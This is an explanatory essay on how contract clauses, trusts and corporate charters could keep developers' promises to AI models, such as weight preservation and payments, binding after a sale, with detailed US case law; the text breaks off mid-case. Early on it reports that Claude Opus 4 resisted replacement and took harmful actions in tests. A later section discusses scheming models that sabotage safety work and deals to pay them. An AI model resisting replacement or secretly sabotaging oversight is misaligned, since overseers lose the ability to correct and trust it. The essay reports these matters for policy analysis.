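# Anti-assignment and change-of-control clauses protecting commitments to AI systems

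## What has been promised to AI models and how a sale can undo it

An anti-assignment clause forbids a party to transfer a contract, or rights or duties under it, without consent. A change-of-control clause sets a consequence, such as a loan falling due, if a party gets a new owner, even if nobody transfers the contract. Lenders, landlords and technology licensors have long used both because they care who they deal with, and a sale can change that quickly.

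Companies that train AI models have recently begun making promises about what will happen to those models, and some researchers want them to also pay models that cooperate. But a developer can be sold, and the buyer will not have made those promises. Anti-assignment clauses, change-of-control clauses and a few related provisions could in principle keep a commitment in force after a sale. No developer is known to have published a commitment to a model that includes one, so the evidence on how they work comes mostly from commercial contracts, bonds, pensions and company charters, and it applies to AI models only by analogy.

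### The promises so far

The most definite promise is in Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025). On 4 November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models it deploys for significant internal use from then on, for "at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who has them can run the model again with suitable hardware and software, but nobody can run it once every copy of the weights is gone.

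Anthropic added that it would interview each model when deprecating it, record any preferences the model had about future models, and keep that record with the weights. It expressly did not commit to acting on those preferences. One of its reasons was safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced, and took harmful actions when the testers left it no ethical way to resist. Anthropic also cited users' attachment to particular models, research on old models and, most speculatively, the possibility that models have morally relevant preferences or experiences. It described preserving weights as a small, low-cost first step.

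A second version followed within three months. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) announced, on 22 January, a long document setting out the values and character the company wants its models to have. The June 2026 text of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* repeats the promise about weights but makes an exception for "extreme cases". It gives one example, a legal requirement to delete the weights, but no full list, so whoever runs the company has some room to decide what else qualifies. The text also extends the promise, saying that Anthropic "will also try to find a way" to preserve the weights if the company ceases to exist. This commits the company only to trying, and the passage names no custodian or fund.

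Anthropic has since gone beyond its promise in one case. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the company kept it available to paying users and, at the model's request, gave it a place to publish essays, but did not commit to doing the same for every model. Ordinarily, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*, the public loses access and the company keeps the weights internally. As of August 2026, Anthropic's developer documentation, *Model deprecations*, still mentioned a commitment to "long-term preservation of model weights" and referred readers to the 2025 text for details.

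OpenAI has offered much less. When it withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted a farewell saying that the company would keep the model's weights "on a special hard drive to give to some historians in the future" (reproduced by LatestLY). The post covers only that model and does not say how long OpenAI will keep the weights. OpenAI (2026) later announced that it was retiring GPT-4o from ChatGPT. That notice concerned access to the model, which did not change at that time for API customers. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user called Lify asked the company to publish a clear policy on what happens to weights at deprecation, which suggests that Lify knew of none. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs.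 This was one observer's impression in late 2025, not a survey of the industry, but it fits the difference between Anthropic's text and Altman's post.

### Statement, contract, trust

All of these promises are public statements that the developer owes to nobody in particular and can revise. Anthropic expects its constitution to change in important ways, and says that it did not choose the word "constitution" to suggest a rigid legal document. Anyone who tried to sue on such a statement would have poor prospects.

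A contract is an exchange of promises between two persons whom the law recognises. If a developer signs a contract to store a model's weights, it owes that duty to the other party, the holder, and cannot cancel it by editing a web page. The holder has a claim against the developer but does not own the weights, and if the developer runs out of money, the holder must wait with the other creditors.

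In a trust, a trustee owns property and must use it for someone's benefit or, where the law allows, for a stated purpose. Money that a developer has already transferred to a trustee no longer belongs to the developer, so a later sale of the developer does not affect it. Putting a promise in trust does not give the same protection, though people sometimes speak as if it did. A trustee can own a contractual right as trust property, and trust law then stops the trustee from squandering it. But the right is still only a claim against a developer that may later be sold.

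Anti-assignment and change-of-control clauses must be part of a contract or a company's governing document. An anti-assignment clause restricts the transfer of a contract. A change-of-control clause says what one party owes the other when a new owner arrives, so it requires two parties and an obligation between them. If Anthropic added a sentence to its 2025 post saying that no buyer may delete the weights, that sentence could be revised like the rest of the post, and the buyer would control the website. A buyer's lawyers also review the target's contracts and charter before closing and negotiate over what they find, but a blog post may not come up in that review.

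Google's history shows the weakness of a mere statement. Its 2004 prospectus featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", but Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* recounts that the motto was not legally binding and that critics have accused the company of abandoning it.

A company's governing documents can offer more protection. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its planned stock-market listing, gives Delaware as its state of incorporation. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, an independent trust holds a special class of Anthropic's stock that will let it elect a majority of the board. Even if that stock passed to someone with no duty to the company's mission, directors would still have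 to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose. These provisions bind the company, but they protect a general mission, and a mission of benefiting humanity does not by itself oblige anyone to keep a particular set of files.

### Who can hold a promise for a model

A model cannot be the other party to the contract because it is not a legal person, so it cannot own property, sign an agreement or bring a lawsuit. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have proposed changing the law to give AI systems such rights. Two proposals from 2025 try to avoid the need for that change by putting a human or an organisation in the model's place.

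Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris set out the first in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*. They consider AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals but are too weak to seize power, and that might reveal what they know, or stop sabotaging safety work, in return for payment. They suggest a foundation whose trustees represent these systems' interests and make contracts on their behalf. The developer would pay by donating money to the foundation for a particular model. The model and the trustees would then decide together whether to spend it on computing time for the model to reflect on its values, give it to a cause the model favours, or invest it for later. Most of the money would sit in escrow, held by a third party until a condition is met, because better tools may later show whether the model kept its side of the bargain. The foundation may therefore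 also have to ensure that the model's weights and the records of its important conversations and actions survive.

The three authors expect that binding trustees to an AI's interests "might be pretty hard", and they do not claim to have solved the legal problem. They want trustees who care about the task for its own sake, and they doubt that the United States is the best place for the foundation. The main advantage they see is that the model has to trust the foundation more than it has to trust the developer.

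*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes a scheme by Nardo that grew out of a discussion with Professor Gabriel Weil and doesn't use a foundation. The developer signs separate contracts with several people whom the model trusts. Each of them promises to recommend publicly that AI systems work for the developer, because a contract needs an obligation on both sides. The developer promises to pay each of them later if checks confirm that the model did as agreed and that it would spend the money acceptably. Each person then promises the model to spend the money as it asks, including any money won by suing a developer that refuses to pay. No court would enforce this promise to the model, so the scheme depends on choosing people who would keep it anyway.

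A sale of the developer affects the two schemes differently. Under the foundation scheme, once the developer has donated the money, a later buyer cannot withhold it, but the buyer could withhold the weights and records if the developer still stores them. Under Nardo's scheme, the developer pays only after the checks, possibly years later. If the sale happens before then, the whole debt is still unpaid and the buyer controls the evidence for the checks.

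It also matters whether the holders work for the developer. Nardo's sixteen illustrative names begin with Amanda Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character at Anthropic. If Anthropic were the developer in the scheme and was sold, the buyer would become her employer, and she would have to sue it to collect. A holder outside the developer would not have this problem.

### A running example

Suppose a developer has signed a contract with a trust company, the holder. The developer must store one model's weights for 50 years and pay the trust company $2 million in ten years, which the trust company will spend on purposes the model chose before its retirement. In return, the trust company has agreed to administer the arrangement. As first signed, the contract has no clause about transfers, mergers or new owners.

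A sale affects the two duties differently. Anyone with $2 million can perform the second, but performing the first requires the weights, which no amount of money can restore if the last copy is lost.

Lawyers have three words for what can happen to such a contract, and everyday speech blurs them.

**Assignment** is the transfer of rights. The trust company could assign its right to receive the $2 million to another trust company, and the developer would then owe the money to that company. The developer also has rights it could assign, chiefly the right to have the trust company do its administrative work.

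**Delegation** means handing a duty to someone else. The developer might pay a data-storage firm to keep the weights, or arrange for a buyer to do it. The developer stays liable, so if the storage firm loses the files, the trust company can still hold the developer to its promise. If delegation ended liability, any debtor could escape a debt by passing it to someone who couldn't pay.

**Novation** replaces one party to a contract with another. The trust company, the developer and a buyer agree that the buyer will owe both duties from then on and the developer will owe nothing. Novation requires the trust company's consent because the trust company gives up its claim against the developer.

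Assumption falls between delegation and novation. The buyer expressly agrees to be bound, but the trust company does not release the developer. The trust company then has two debtors, which is usually its best position. When business people say that a company "assigned the contract" to a buyer, they tend to mean that the company assigned its rights and delegated its duties, and that the buyer assumed those duties.

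### Four ways to sell a developer

A developer that intends to keep its promises may still be sold. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Boston 25 News that Elon Musk's offer for Twitter was so far above the advisers' valuation that directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they distrusted him. Directors of a public benefit corporation, the form both Anthropic and OpenAI have, are freer to weigh factors other than price. But they are not obliged to refuse a buyer, and a company in financial trouble may have few alternatives to selling.

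How a sale affects the promise depends heavily on the sale's legal form. The table shows what happens under four common forms in the running example, assuming the contract has no protective clause.

| Form of deal | What happens | Who owes the promise afterwards | Who has the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share sale | The buyer purchases the developer's shares from its shareholders | The developer, now under the buyer's control | The developer |
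| Asset sale | The buyer purchases selected property from the developer | The developer, unless the buyer assumes the promise | The buyer, if the weights are among the assets sold |
| Forward merger | The developer merges into the buyer, or into a subsidiary of the buyer, and ceases to exist | The surviving company | The surviving company |
| Reverse triangular merger | A subsidiary of the buyer merges into the developer, which survives as the buyer's subsidiary | The developer, now under the buyer's control | The developer |

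An asset sale does the most damage because it can separate the duty to store a model from the model's weights. A buyer can choose what to acquire, and it will probably want the models without a 50-year storage obligation. If the purchase agreement includes the weights but not the contract, the developer must still provide the storage but may have nothing left to store. The developer could keep a copy of the weights, but a buyer paying for exclusive control has good reason to forbid that. The buyer ordinarily takes on only the obligations it agrees to, though courts sometimes hold it to the seller's debts, for example in cases of fraud.

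The developer is left with the sale price and often no business. Its shareholders will want the cash, so the usual next step is to dissolve the company. Delaware requires a dissolving corporation to pay or make reasonable provision for the contractual claims it knows of, including those not yet due, so the $2 million has some protection. The trust company could not get the weights from the developer, which has sold them, but it could claim damages for the lost storage if it could establish the amount.

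In a forward merger the developer ceases to exist as a legal entity, but its contracts continue. Under section 259 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, the surviving company takes over the property and debts of both companies. Lawyers call this a transfer "by operation of law" because the statute transfers everything without a separate deed for each contract. The survivor therefore has the weights and owes the storage and the $2 million. If the survivor is a subsidiary the buyer set up for the merger, the trust company's claim is against that subsidiary, which may have few assets beyond those the developer brought into it.

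A share sale and a reverse triangular merger have much the same effect. The developer still exists afterwards, with the same contracts and servers, and on paper the trust company has lost nothing. Large acquisitions often take the reverse triangular form because it leaves the target's contracts and licences in place. But the new owner appoints the directors, who can later move the valuable models to another company in the group, pay out the cash as dividends within the limits that corporate law sets, and leave the developer as a shell that owes $2 million and cannot pay it. A parent company is not liable for its subsidiary's contracts merely because it owns the shares. The directors could also decide that storing an obsolete model is a waste of money, delete it, and wait to see whether the trust company sues.

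Anthropic's actual wording sets the promise's minimum term by the life of the company, where the running example uses a fixed term, and this gives odd results in the same four deals. After a share sale or a reverse triangular merger, Anthropic would still exist and the promise, read literally, would continue, but the new owner could rewrite it. After an asset sale, Anthropic would still exist and still be committed, but the buyer would have the weights, and the minimum term would end if Anthropic were dissolved. A forward merger would end Anthropic's separate existence on the day of closing. The buyer could then argue, with some justification, that the promised period was over and that only the undertaking to "try to find a way" remained, made by a company that no longer existed.

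## What an anti-assignment clause forbids and what happens when it is broken

The contract in the running example has no clause about transfers. A lawyer who added one would probably start from a standard form like this:

> Neither party may assign any of its rights or delegate any of its duties under this agreement, in whole or in part, without the prior written consent of the other party. Any purported assignment or delegation in breach of this section is void.

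Many commercial contracts include a similar clause near the end, and the parties may barely discuss it. It needs more care here because, although restricting the developer helps the model, the clause also restricts the trust company, which can hurt the model.

### What the words cover

The clause mentions rights and duties separately because a ban on assigning "the contract" normally stops a party from handing over its duties but leaves it free to assign its rights, under section 322(1) of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts. Many contracts contain only that narrower ban. (The Restatement, the American Law Institute's summary of American contract law, is not a statute, but judges often follow it.) Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Contracts That Prohibit Assignment* (2016) gives the same rule for sales of goods. If the running example banned only the assignment of "the contract", the developer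 could not delegate the storage, but the trust company could still sell its right to the $2 million. When a contract permits assignment of "the contract", most courts take the phrase to cover both rights and duties, according to the law firm Baker Donelson.

The phrase "in whole or in part" makes clear that the clause also forbids partial transfers. The developer cannot pass the storage to another company and keep only the payment, and the trust company cannot sell half of the $2 million. The word "any" arguably covers partial transfers already, but lawyers add the phrase to avoid doubt.

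The clause requires written consent before any assignment. It sets no standard for refusing, so each party is largely free to refuse for its own reasons. Some contracts add that neither party may refuse unreasonably. Under the clause's second sentence, an assignment made without the required consent is "null and void".

### Limiting the developer

Suppose the developer wants to hand both duties to a buyer with little money and no experience securing large files. Even without the clause, the developer would stay liable under section 318 of the Restatement unless the trust company agreed to release it. *Delegation of Performance; Assignment of Rights*, published by the New York State Senate, sets the same rule for sales of goods in New York. A contract can also allow a substitution in advance. LibreTexts' *Delegation of Duties* gives the example of a mortgage that lets any purchaser of the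 house replace the seller as the debtor.

The clause therefore adds nothing to the developer's liability, but it lets the trust company object earlier. Under section 318, a party may usually delegate its duties unless the other side has a substantial interest in having that party perform or supervise the work. The trust company might persuade a court that it has such an interest in who keeps a unique set of files. Its case would be much weaker for the $2 million, since money is the same whoever pays it. With the clause, it does not need to make either case. It can object when the developer announces the handover, while the weights still exist, instead of suing for damages after the buyer has lost them. A developer that needs the trust company's consent also has a reason to offer something in return, such as a deposit or the buyer's express assumption of the duties. The right to object early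 is most valuable if the developer is about to become a shell company.

The standard wording can also restrict the developer too much. If the developer stores its files with a cloud provider, a strict reading of "delegate any of its duties" would require the trust company's consent whenever the developer changed providers. A better clause would let the developer use storage contractors under its own supervision and require consent only if it handed over the whole responsibility.

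### Limiting the holder

The trust company may resign, close or lose its appointment during the 50 years. Its successor will need the rights to the storage and the $2 million. Under the standard clause, transferring those rights requires the consent of the developer, which owes both. After a sale, the buyer controls the developer's answer and could refuse consent or not reply, then argue that the new trustee has no right to sue. The new trustee might answer that a change of trustee is not an assignment, particularly where trust law moves the property to the successor automatically. That may well be right, but the model's representative should not have to win a lawsuit on the point before it can enforce the promise.

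Limiting the holder's right to transfer the claim is still useful. The developer has a fair interest in knowing whom it owes, and the model benefits if its representative cannot sell the $2 million claim to a stranger at a discount. A clause can permit transfers only to a successor trustee and require notice to the developer but not its consent.

New York's highest court considered a notice requirement of this kind in *Brettler v. Allianz Life Insurance Company of North America* (2023), in an opinion by Judge Halligan. Allianz had issued an $8 million life insurance policy under which an assignment took effect "upon Notice". A family trust sold the policy to Miryem Muschel and informed Allianz. Muschel later transferred it back, but nobody informed Allianz. When the trustee sued Allianz for treating the policy as lapsed, the court held that he could not enforce the policy, because the second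 transfer did not bind an insurer that had received no notice. But it held that the notice requirement was not an anti-assignment clause, because the owner could bind Allianz at any time by giving notice and Allianz could not refuse. The agreement between Muschel and the trust remained valid, and the court noted that the trust could have dropped its case, given notice and sued again.

A notice requirement would suit the running example well. The developer would learn whom to pay but could not block the replacement, and a successor that forgot to give notice could generally correct the mistake. The holder's half of the clause might then read:

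> The holder may assign all of its rights to any successor trustee, effective when the developer receives written notice. Any other purported assignment by the holder is null and void.

### A void transfer or a breach

A transfer that breaks an anti-assignment clause may still take effect. Weil's *Stuff You Might Need to Know*, a law firm's commentary, distinguishes the power to assign from the right to assign. If the contract removes the power, the transfer fails, but if it removes only the right, the transfer takes effect and the other party can claim damages for breach. Under section 322(2)(b) of the Restatement, a ban on assigning rights allows a claim for damages but does not block the transfer, unless the parties show a different intention.

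For most purposes, a claim for breach is a poor substitute for having the assignment treated as void. The injured party must show a loss, and it often has none, since it can usually pay one creditor as easily as another.

Judge Froessel's opinion in *Allhusen v. Caristo Construction Corporation* (1952) is the leading New York authority on the wording of anti-assignment clauses. Caristo, a general contractor, had hired the Kroo Painting Company to paint public schools in New York City. Their contracts provided that any assignment of the contract, or of money due under it, "shall be void" without Caristo's written consent. Kroo assigned the money to a bank without asking, and the bank assigned it to Herman Allhusen, who sued Caristo for $11,650.

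Allhusen lost because Kroo's contracts expressly made the assignment void. Earlier New York courts had read looser wording, such as "This contract not to be assigned", as only a promise not to assign, so the assignment stood and the other side got damages. Froessel accepted that reading for unclear clauses, but he thought that reading Kroo's clause as a promise would distort the language. He also rejected the argument that the clause unlawfully restrained the sale of property, because Allhusen's claim came from the same contract that contained the restriction. *Brettler* restated this as current New York law, under which a forbidden assignment fails if the contract clearly says it is void, and otherwise stands but leaves the assignor owing damages.

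In the running example, "null and void" helps if the developer tries to assign its own rights, because the trust company could refuse to administer the arrangement for a buyer it had not approved. The phrase helps less if the developer delegates its duty, because a void delegation leaves the developer with the duty it already had and does not bring back files it has handed over.

If an anti-assignment clause makes assignments "null and void" with no exception for successors, the developer has a complete defence against a successor trustee who tries to collect the $2 million. If the clause were only a promise not to assign, the new trustee could collect the money, and the old trustee would owe the developer damages, probably trivial ones. Froessel quoted an older case, *Devlin v. Mayor of New York*, in which the court said that a contract may exclude even personal representatives, the people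 who administer a dead person's estate. Under Nardo's scheme, individuals hold the developer's promises for years, so a developer that inserted such an exclusion could escape its debt when those individuals died.

### Delaware's dispute over "void"

The Delaware cases concern whether a party can lose the protection of a "void" clause by going along with a forbidden transfer. Courts have long had rules against accepting an act and objecting to it later, including waiver, ratification and acquiescence. These rules can save a voidable act, which is valid until someone successfully challenges it, but traditionally they cannot save an act that is void from the start.

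In *CompoSecure v. CardUX*, decided by the Delaware Supreme Court in 2018, a maker of metal payment cards, CompoSecure, wanted to escape a sales agreement that entitled CardUX to a 15 percent commission on certain sales, including a large Amazon order that CardUX had not helped to win. CompoSecure was a limited liability company (LLC), and its members' agreement required board and investor approval for certain activities. Under that agreement, anything done without approval was "void and of no force or effect whatsoever". The court said that, if the requirement applied, those words would override the ordinary rule and nobody could ratify the sales agreement. The trial court later found that the requirement did not apply, so CompoSecure remained bound. The following year, in *Absalom v. Saint Gervais*, the Court of Chancery, Delaware's main business court, extended the reasoning to a transfer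 of an LLC interest that the members' agreement called "null and void". Without those words, the transfer would probably have been only voidable, as the law firm McCarter & English explains in *Delaware Court of Chancery Decides Null and Void Statement Overrides the Common*.

The dispute became acute in a case about XRI, a water-recycling company. Its founders, Gregory Holifield and Matthew Gabriel, had sold control to Morgan Stanley funds in 2016. The LLC agreement let a member transfer units to a company he wholly owned if he received nothing in exchange, and it made other unapproved transfers "void". In June 2018 Holifield transferred his units to his own company, Blue, as part of a deal in which an investment fund lent $3.5 million to another of his businesses. Gabriel, by then XRI's chief executive, had helped with the idea and signed off on the transfer. XRI received the full loan documents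 in April 2019, and its lawyers concluded that Holifield had breached the agreement. They wrote to reserve XRI's rights, but XRI then did nothing for eighteen months. It claimed that the transfer was void only after Holifield's business defaulted on a separate loan from XRI.

The trial judge found that XRI had acquiesced, and he gave the lawyers' letters little weight because they used stock language. He still ruled for XRI because he considered himself bound by *CompoSecure*, but he urged the Supreme Court to change the rule. The Supreme Court declined in *Holifield v. XRI Investment Holdings LLC* (2023). In an opinion by Justice Valihura, it held that members of an LLC may agree to make a forbidden transfer incurably void, so that no later conduct can make it valid, and that XRI's members had done so.

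The opinion is narrower than some summaries of the trial ruling suggest. Weil's *Warning*, written before the appeal, treats the word "void" as nearly decisive. Valihura wrote that no specific wording is necessary and that "void" on its own may be ambiguous. In XRI's agreement, other terms supported the stricter reading, including a ban on recording a forbidden transfer in the company's books. She also relied heavily on Delaware's LLC statute, which gives members exceptional freedom to write their own rules.

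Delaware's legislature has since changed the rule in *XRI* that silence can never cure a void transfer of an LLC interest. A 2021 amendment had already let the people whose approval was needed for a void act ratify it, but the Delaware Supreme Court read it as covering only acts of the company, not transfers by its members. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, in force since 1 August 2025, extends ratification to acts of members, managers and other persons. It also lets people ratify by implication, including by "inaction, or acquiescence". The law firm Richards, Layton & Finger, in *Proposed Amendments to Delaware's LLC and Partnership Acts* (2025), confirms that the drafters meant to replace the *XRI* rule.

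The running example is an ordinary contract, so neither *XRI* nor the 2025 statute governs it directly. The closest Delaware case that Valihura discussed is *Paul v. Chromalytics* (1975). The court enforced an ordinary anti-assignment clause against a man who had acquired a promissory note, but he could still sue whoever had assigned it to him. The court also rejected his argument that the other side had waived the clause, so the case does not settle whether a clear waiver would have changed the result. A trust company that learns of a forbidden transfer should therefore assume that silence may count against it, and should follow a letter of protest with action.

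### Rights that the clause may not reach

American courts and legislators are generally reluctant to let parties make contractual rights untransferable. *Contract Law's Transferability Bias*, a law review article, criticises them for this and argues that they wrongly picture contracts as impersonal exchanges. The criticism has some force for a promise to a model, whose representative holds that role because someone trusts it. But a drafter has to work within current law, and two of its limits matter here.

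Under section 322(2)(a) of the Restatement, a ban on assigning rights under a contract does not normally cover a claim for damages for breach of the whole contract. Weil discusses a 2021 case, *Partner Reinsurance v. RPM Mortgage*, in which a federal court in New York applied this rule under Delaware law. RPM had agreed to buy Entitle Direct, but the deal collapsed. Entitle then merged with another company and assigned its claims against RPM to one of its own shareholders, Partner Re. The failed merger agreement prohibited assignment of "any or all" rights and made any prohibited assignment void, but the court let Partner Re sue. The court distinguished a claim for damages from a payment that falls due under a contract before any breach, which the clause does cover.

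If the developer deletes the weights and repudiates the whole contract, the trust company can therefore probably assign its claim for damages to a successor, even under a badly drafted clause. This reasoning doesn't cover the $2 million while it is still a future payment. The same part of the Restatement also exempts rights that a party has earned by fully performing its side of the contract. The trust company must keep administering the arrangement, so it would have trouble using that exemption before the end. A person in Nardo's scheme who has already made the promised public recommendation might qualify much earlier. Parties can override both exemptions, but only explicitly.

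The second limit comes from Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that every American state has adopted with variations. It governs loans secured on personal property and many sales of rights to payment. Businesses often borrow against money that customers owe them, which would be difficult if every customer's contract prohibited it. Section 9-406 overrides many contractual bans on assigning rights to payment. An official comment, reproduced in the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Adopt the Model Revised Article 9 Secured Transactions*, describes the section as building on earlier case law that had largely removed legal restrictions on assigning such rights as security. Section 9-408 overrides bans on using other contractual rights as collateral, but the lender cannot enforce its interest against the other party to the contract. Kroo's claim for painting work is the kind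 of right that section 9-406 now covers, so the clause in *Allhusen* would probably not stop a bank today, although courts still follow the case on how to read the wording of such clauses.

In the running example, the uniform text would work roughly as follows.

| What a party wants to transfer | Effect of Article 9 on the ban |
|---|---|
| The trust company's right to the $2 million, if it is payment for services | Section 9-406 overrides the ban for both loans and sales, and the developer may have to pay the new owner |
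| The same right, if it is a debt of another kind | Section 9-406 overrides the ban for loans; for an ordinary sale, section 9-408 lets the new owner acquire the right but not enforce it against the developer |
| The trust company's right to have the weights stored | Section 9-408 lets a lender take it as collateral, but not demand storage |
| The developer's right to the trust company's services | Section 9-408 lets a lender take it as collateral, but not demand the services |
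| The developer's duties to store and pay | None, because the sections concern rights |

It is unclear which of the first two rows applies. The trust company will spend the $2 million for the model rather than keep it as a fee, and the contract also includes a storage duty that has nothing to do with money. A court might decide that the contract is not mainly about payment, in which case only section 9-408 would apply. Putting the payment in a separate contract would reduce the uncertainty.

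The overrides do not solve the problem of replacing a trustee. Article 9 excludes the assignment of a right to payment to someone who also takes over the duties under the contract, as a successor trustee would, so the anti-assignment clause still needs the express exception for successors. The developer also cannot rely on the clause to stop the trust company from borrowing against the model's money. A restriction in the trust's own governing document would work better, because section 9-406 is aimed at terms agreed between the debtor and the party assigning the debt.

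### Selling the weights without the contract

Even a well-drafted clause has a serious gap, because it restricts transfers of the contract but not of the weights, which are property the developer needs to perform the contract. If the developer sells the weights and keeps the contract, it has assigned no right and delegated no duty. It therefore does not need the trust company's consent, and there is no transfer of the contract to treat as "null and void."

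The result is the same as in the unprotected asset sale described earlier. If the developer has sold its only copy and cannot get another, it has made its own performance impossible, so the trust company can probably treat the sale as a repudiation and claim damages at once. But that claim comes from the storage promise and would exist even without an anti-assignment clause.

Adding "directly or indirectly" before "assign", as the parties did in the RPM agreement, is unlikely to help, because those words still refer to transfers of rights under the agreement. The contract needs a separate term that forbids the developer to transfer the weights unless it keeps a usable copy or the buyer takes on the storage duty. A merger or a sale of the developer's shares can also fall outside the anti-assignment clause, because a court may find that nobody has assigned anything.

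## When a merger or share sale counts as an assignment

If the developer in the running example merges into a buyer, its contracts pass to the buyer even though nobody has signed a transfer. Lawyers often add the words "by operation of law or otherwise" to an anti-assignment clause to make it cover such cases.

Mergers are the main business example of a transfer by operation of law. Section 259 of Delaware's corporation statute ends the separate existence of every merging company except the one into which the others merge, so it matters whether the company that signed the contract survived.

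### When the contracting company disappears

In *Star Cellular v. Baton Rouge CGSA* (1993), a partnership's general partner could "transfer or assign" its interest only after notice to the other partners and a unanimous vote. The general partner, a BellSouth subsidiary according to Quimbee's *Star Cellular Telephone Co., Inc. v. Baton Rouge CGSA, Inc.*, merged into another company and ceased to exist. Two limited partners sued, claiming that the merger was a forbidden transfer. Vice Chancellor Parsons reviews the case in *Meso Scale Diagnostics, LLC v. Roche Diagnostics GmbH* (2013), now the leading decision on a different kind of merger.

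The Court of Chancery found the word "transfer" ambiguous. It could mean a deliberate handing over of rights, or any movement of rights, including one caused by a merger. Parties who wanted to forbid all mergers, the court reasoned, would probably have mentioned mergers or transfers by operation of law. It then set a test for unclear clauses. A court should not presume that the parties meant to forbid a merger if three things are true:

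- the clause does not explicitly forbid a transfer by merger;
- performance by the original party is not a material condition of the contract;
- the transfer creates no unreasonable risk for the other parties.

The merger had not materially increased the limited partners' risks, so they lost, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the decision in 1994.

The standard clause in the running example does not mention operation of law, so this test would probably govern a merger of the developer into a buyer. The trust company could argue that it chose this developer to look after a unique set of files. The buyer would reply that the survivor has the same servers and perhaps the same staff. On the $2 million, the trust company would have to show that the survivor is less likely to pay, for instance because it now owes the money the buyer borrowed for the purchase. Either of the trust company's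 arguments might succeed, but it would have to litigate to find out.

Adding "by operation of law" usually avoids that uncertainty. In *Tenneco Automotive v. El Paso* (2002), the Court of Chancery said the phrase "would be commonly understood to include a merger". Tenneco had merged into another company during a lawsuit over an insurance agreement, and the agreement forbade assignment "by operation of law or otherwise". On its own, that clause would have stopped the successor from taking over the case. But the court found that the clause conflicted with other parts of the agreement, held it ambiguous and applied the *Star Cellular* test. El Paso could not identify any harm from the merger, so the successor took Tenneco's place. A drafter who adds the phrase needs to check the rest of the contract for terms implying that either party can be replaced freely.

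### When the contracting company survives

In a reverse triangular merger, the company that signed the contract survives. *Meso Scale* addressed whether the same phrase covers such a merger, on facts that favoured the party objecting to it.

Two related companies, together called Meso, claimed rights in a diagnostic testing technology owned by IGEN. The drug group Roche bought IGEN in 2003, after IGEN had moved its patents to a new company, BioVeris. Meso consented to these arrangements in a document that barred each party from assigning its rights, interests or obligations, "by operation of law or otherwise", without the others' written consent. Four years later Roche bought BioVeris for about $600 million by merging a Roche subsidiary into it, and BioVeris survived under Roche's ownership. Roche wanted only the patents. Within months it had closed BioVeris's research and development plant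 and given each employee a leaving date, which left BioVeris with the patents but little else as a business.

Meso sued because nobody had obtained its consent. In 2011 Parsons refused to dismiss the claim. No Delaware decision had directly addressed the question, and he thought it plausible that the parties had meant the phrase to cover mergers that work like assignments, even if it did not cover mere changes of control.

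After reviewing the evidence, Parsons ruled for Roche in 2013 without a trial on this claim. He accepted that the clause could reasonably cover the patents, but found that BioVeris had not assigned them, because they belonged to it both before and after the merger. Section 259 supported this reading because it makes an exception for the company into which the others merge. Most legal commentators also thought that a reverse triangular merger assigns nothing, so parties negotiating in 2003 would hardly have expected the standard phrase to cover one. *Star Cellular* and *Tenneco* did not help Meso, since in both cases the contracting company had disappeared. If Meso wanted protection against a new owner, Parsons wrote, it could have negotiated a change-of-control provision.

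Meso also relied on an exception in the clause that allowed BioVeris to convert from a limited liability company into a corporation. It argued that the exception would be unnecessary unless even a change of legal form counted as an assignment. Parsons answered that a reverse triangular merger does not change the survivor's form, and that the exception may have been a precaution against Meso demanding money for its consent. The law firm Young Conaway (2017), writing about leases, warns that modern conversion statutes make the application of old standard clauses "ambiguous at best". Since 2006, Delaware's LLC statute has provided that a converted company is the same entity as before, which weakens any claim that it has assigned its contracts.

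In *Meso Scale Diagnostics, LLC* (2015), the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the final judgment in the case, but for the reasons in a 2014 opinion on another claim. That opinion held that Meso had not shown it was a party to a separate licence, as the law firm Potter Anderson explains in *Meso Scale Diagnostics, LLC v. Roche Diagnostics GMBH*. The affirmance therefore adds little authority to the merger ruling.

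### A successor that lost $1 million

A ban on assignment by operation of law can do the most harm to a party waiting to be paid. Judge LeGrow's 2020 Delaware Superior Court opinion in *MTA Canada Royalty Corp. v. Compania Minera Pangea, S.A. de C.V.* is the clearest example.

In 2016 Compania Minera Pangea (CMP) bought mineral rights in the El Gallo mine in Mexico from a company called Alberta. It paid $5.25 million at closing and promised another $1 million on 30 June 2018 if the mine was still operating then. Exploration or clean-up work alone would not count. Clause 6.12 forbade Alberta to assign the agreement, or any rights or obligations under it, by operation of law or otherwise, without CMP's written consent, and made any such assignment "null and void". CMP could assign freely, as long as the new party assumed the obligations and CMP remained liable.

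Alberta's owner, Coeur Mining, sold all of Alberta's shares in 2017 but tried to keep the right to the $1 million. On 1 July 2017 Alberta combined with Global Royalty Corp. under Canadian law, in a transaction that both sides treated as equivalent to a Delaware merger. Global survived and renamed itself MTA Canada Royalty Corp., and Alberta ceased to exist. CMP then refused to pay.

Coeur sued first, and the court dismissed its claim in 2019. The right had belonged to Alberta, and owning Alberta's shares did not transfer it to Coeur. Clause 6.12 would have voided any assignment of the right from Alberta to Coeur. MTA then sued as Alberta's successor.

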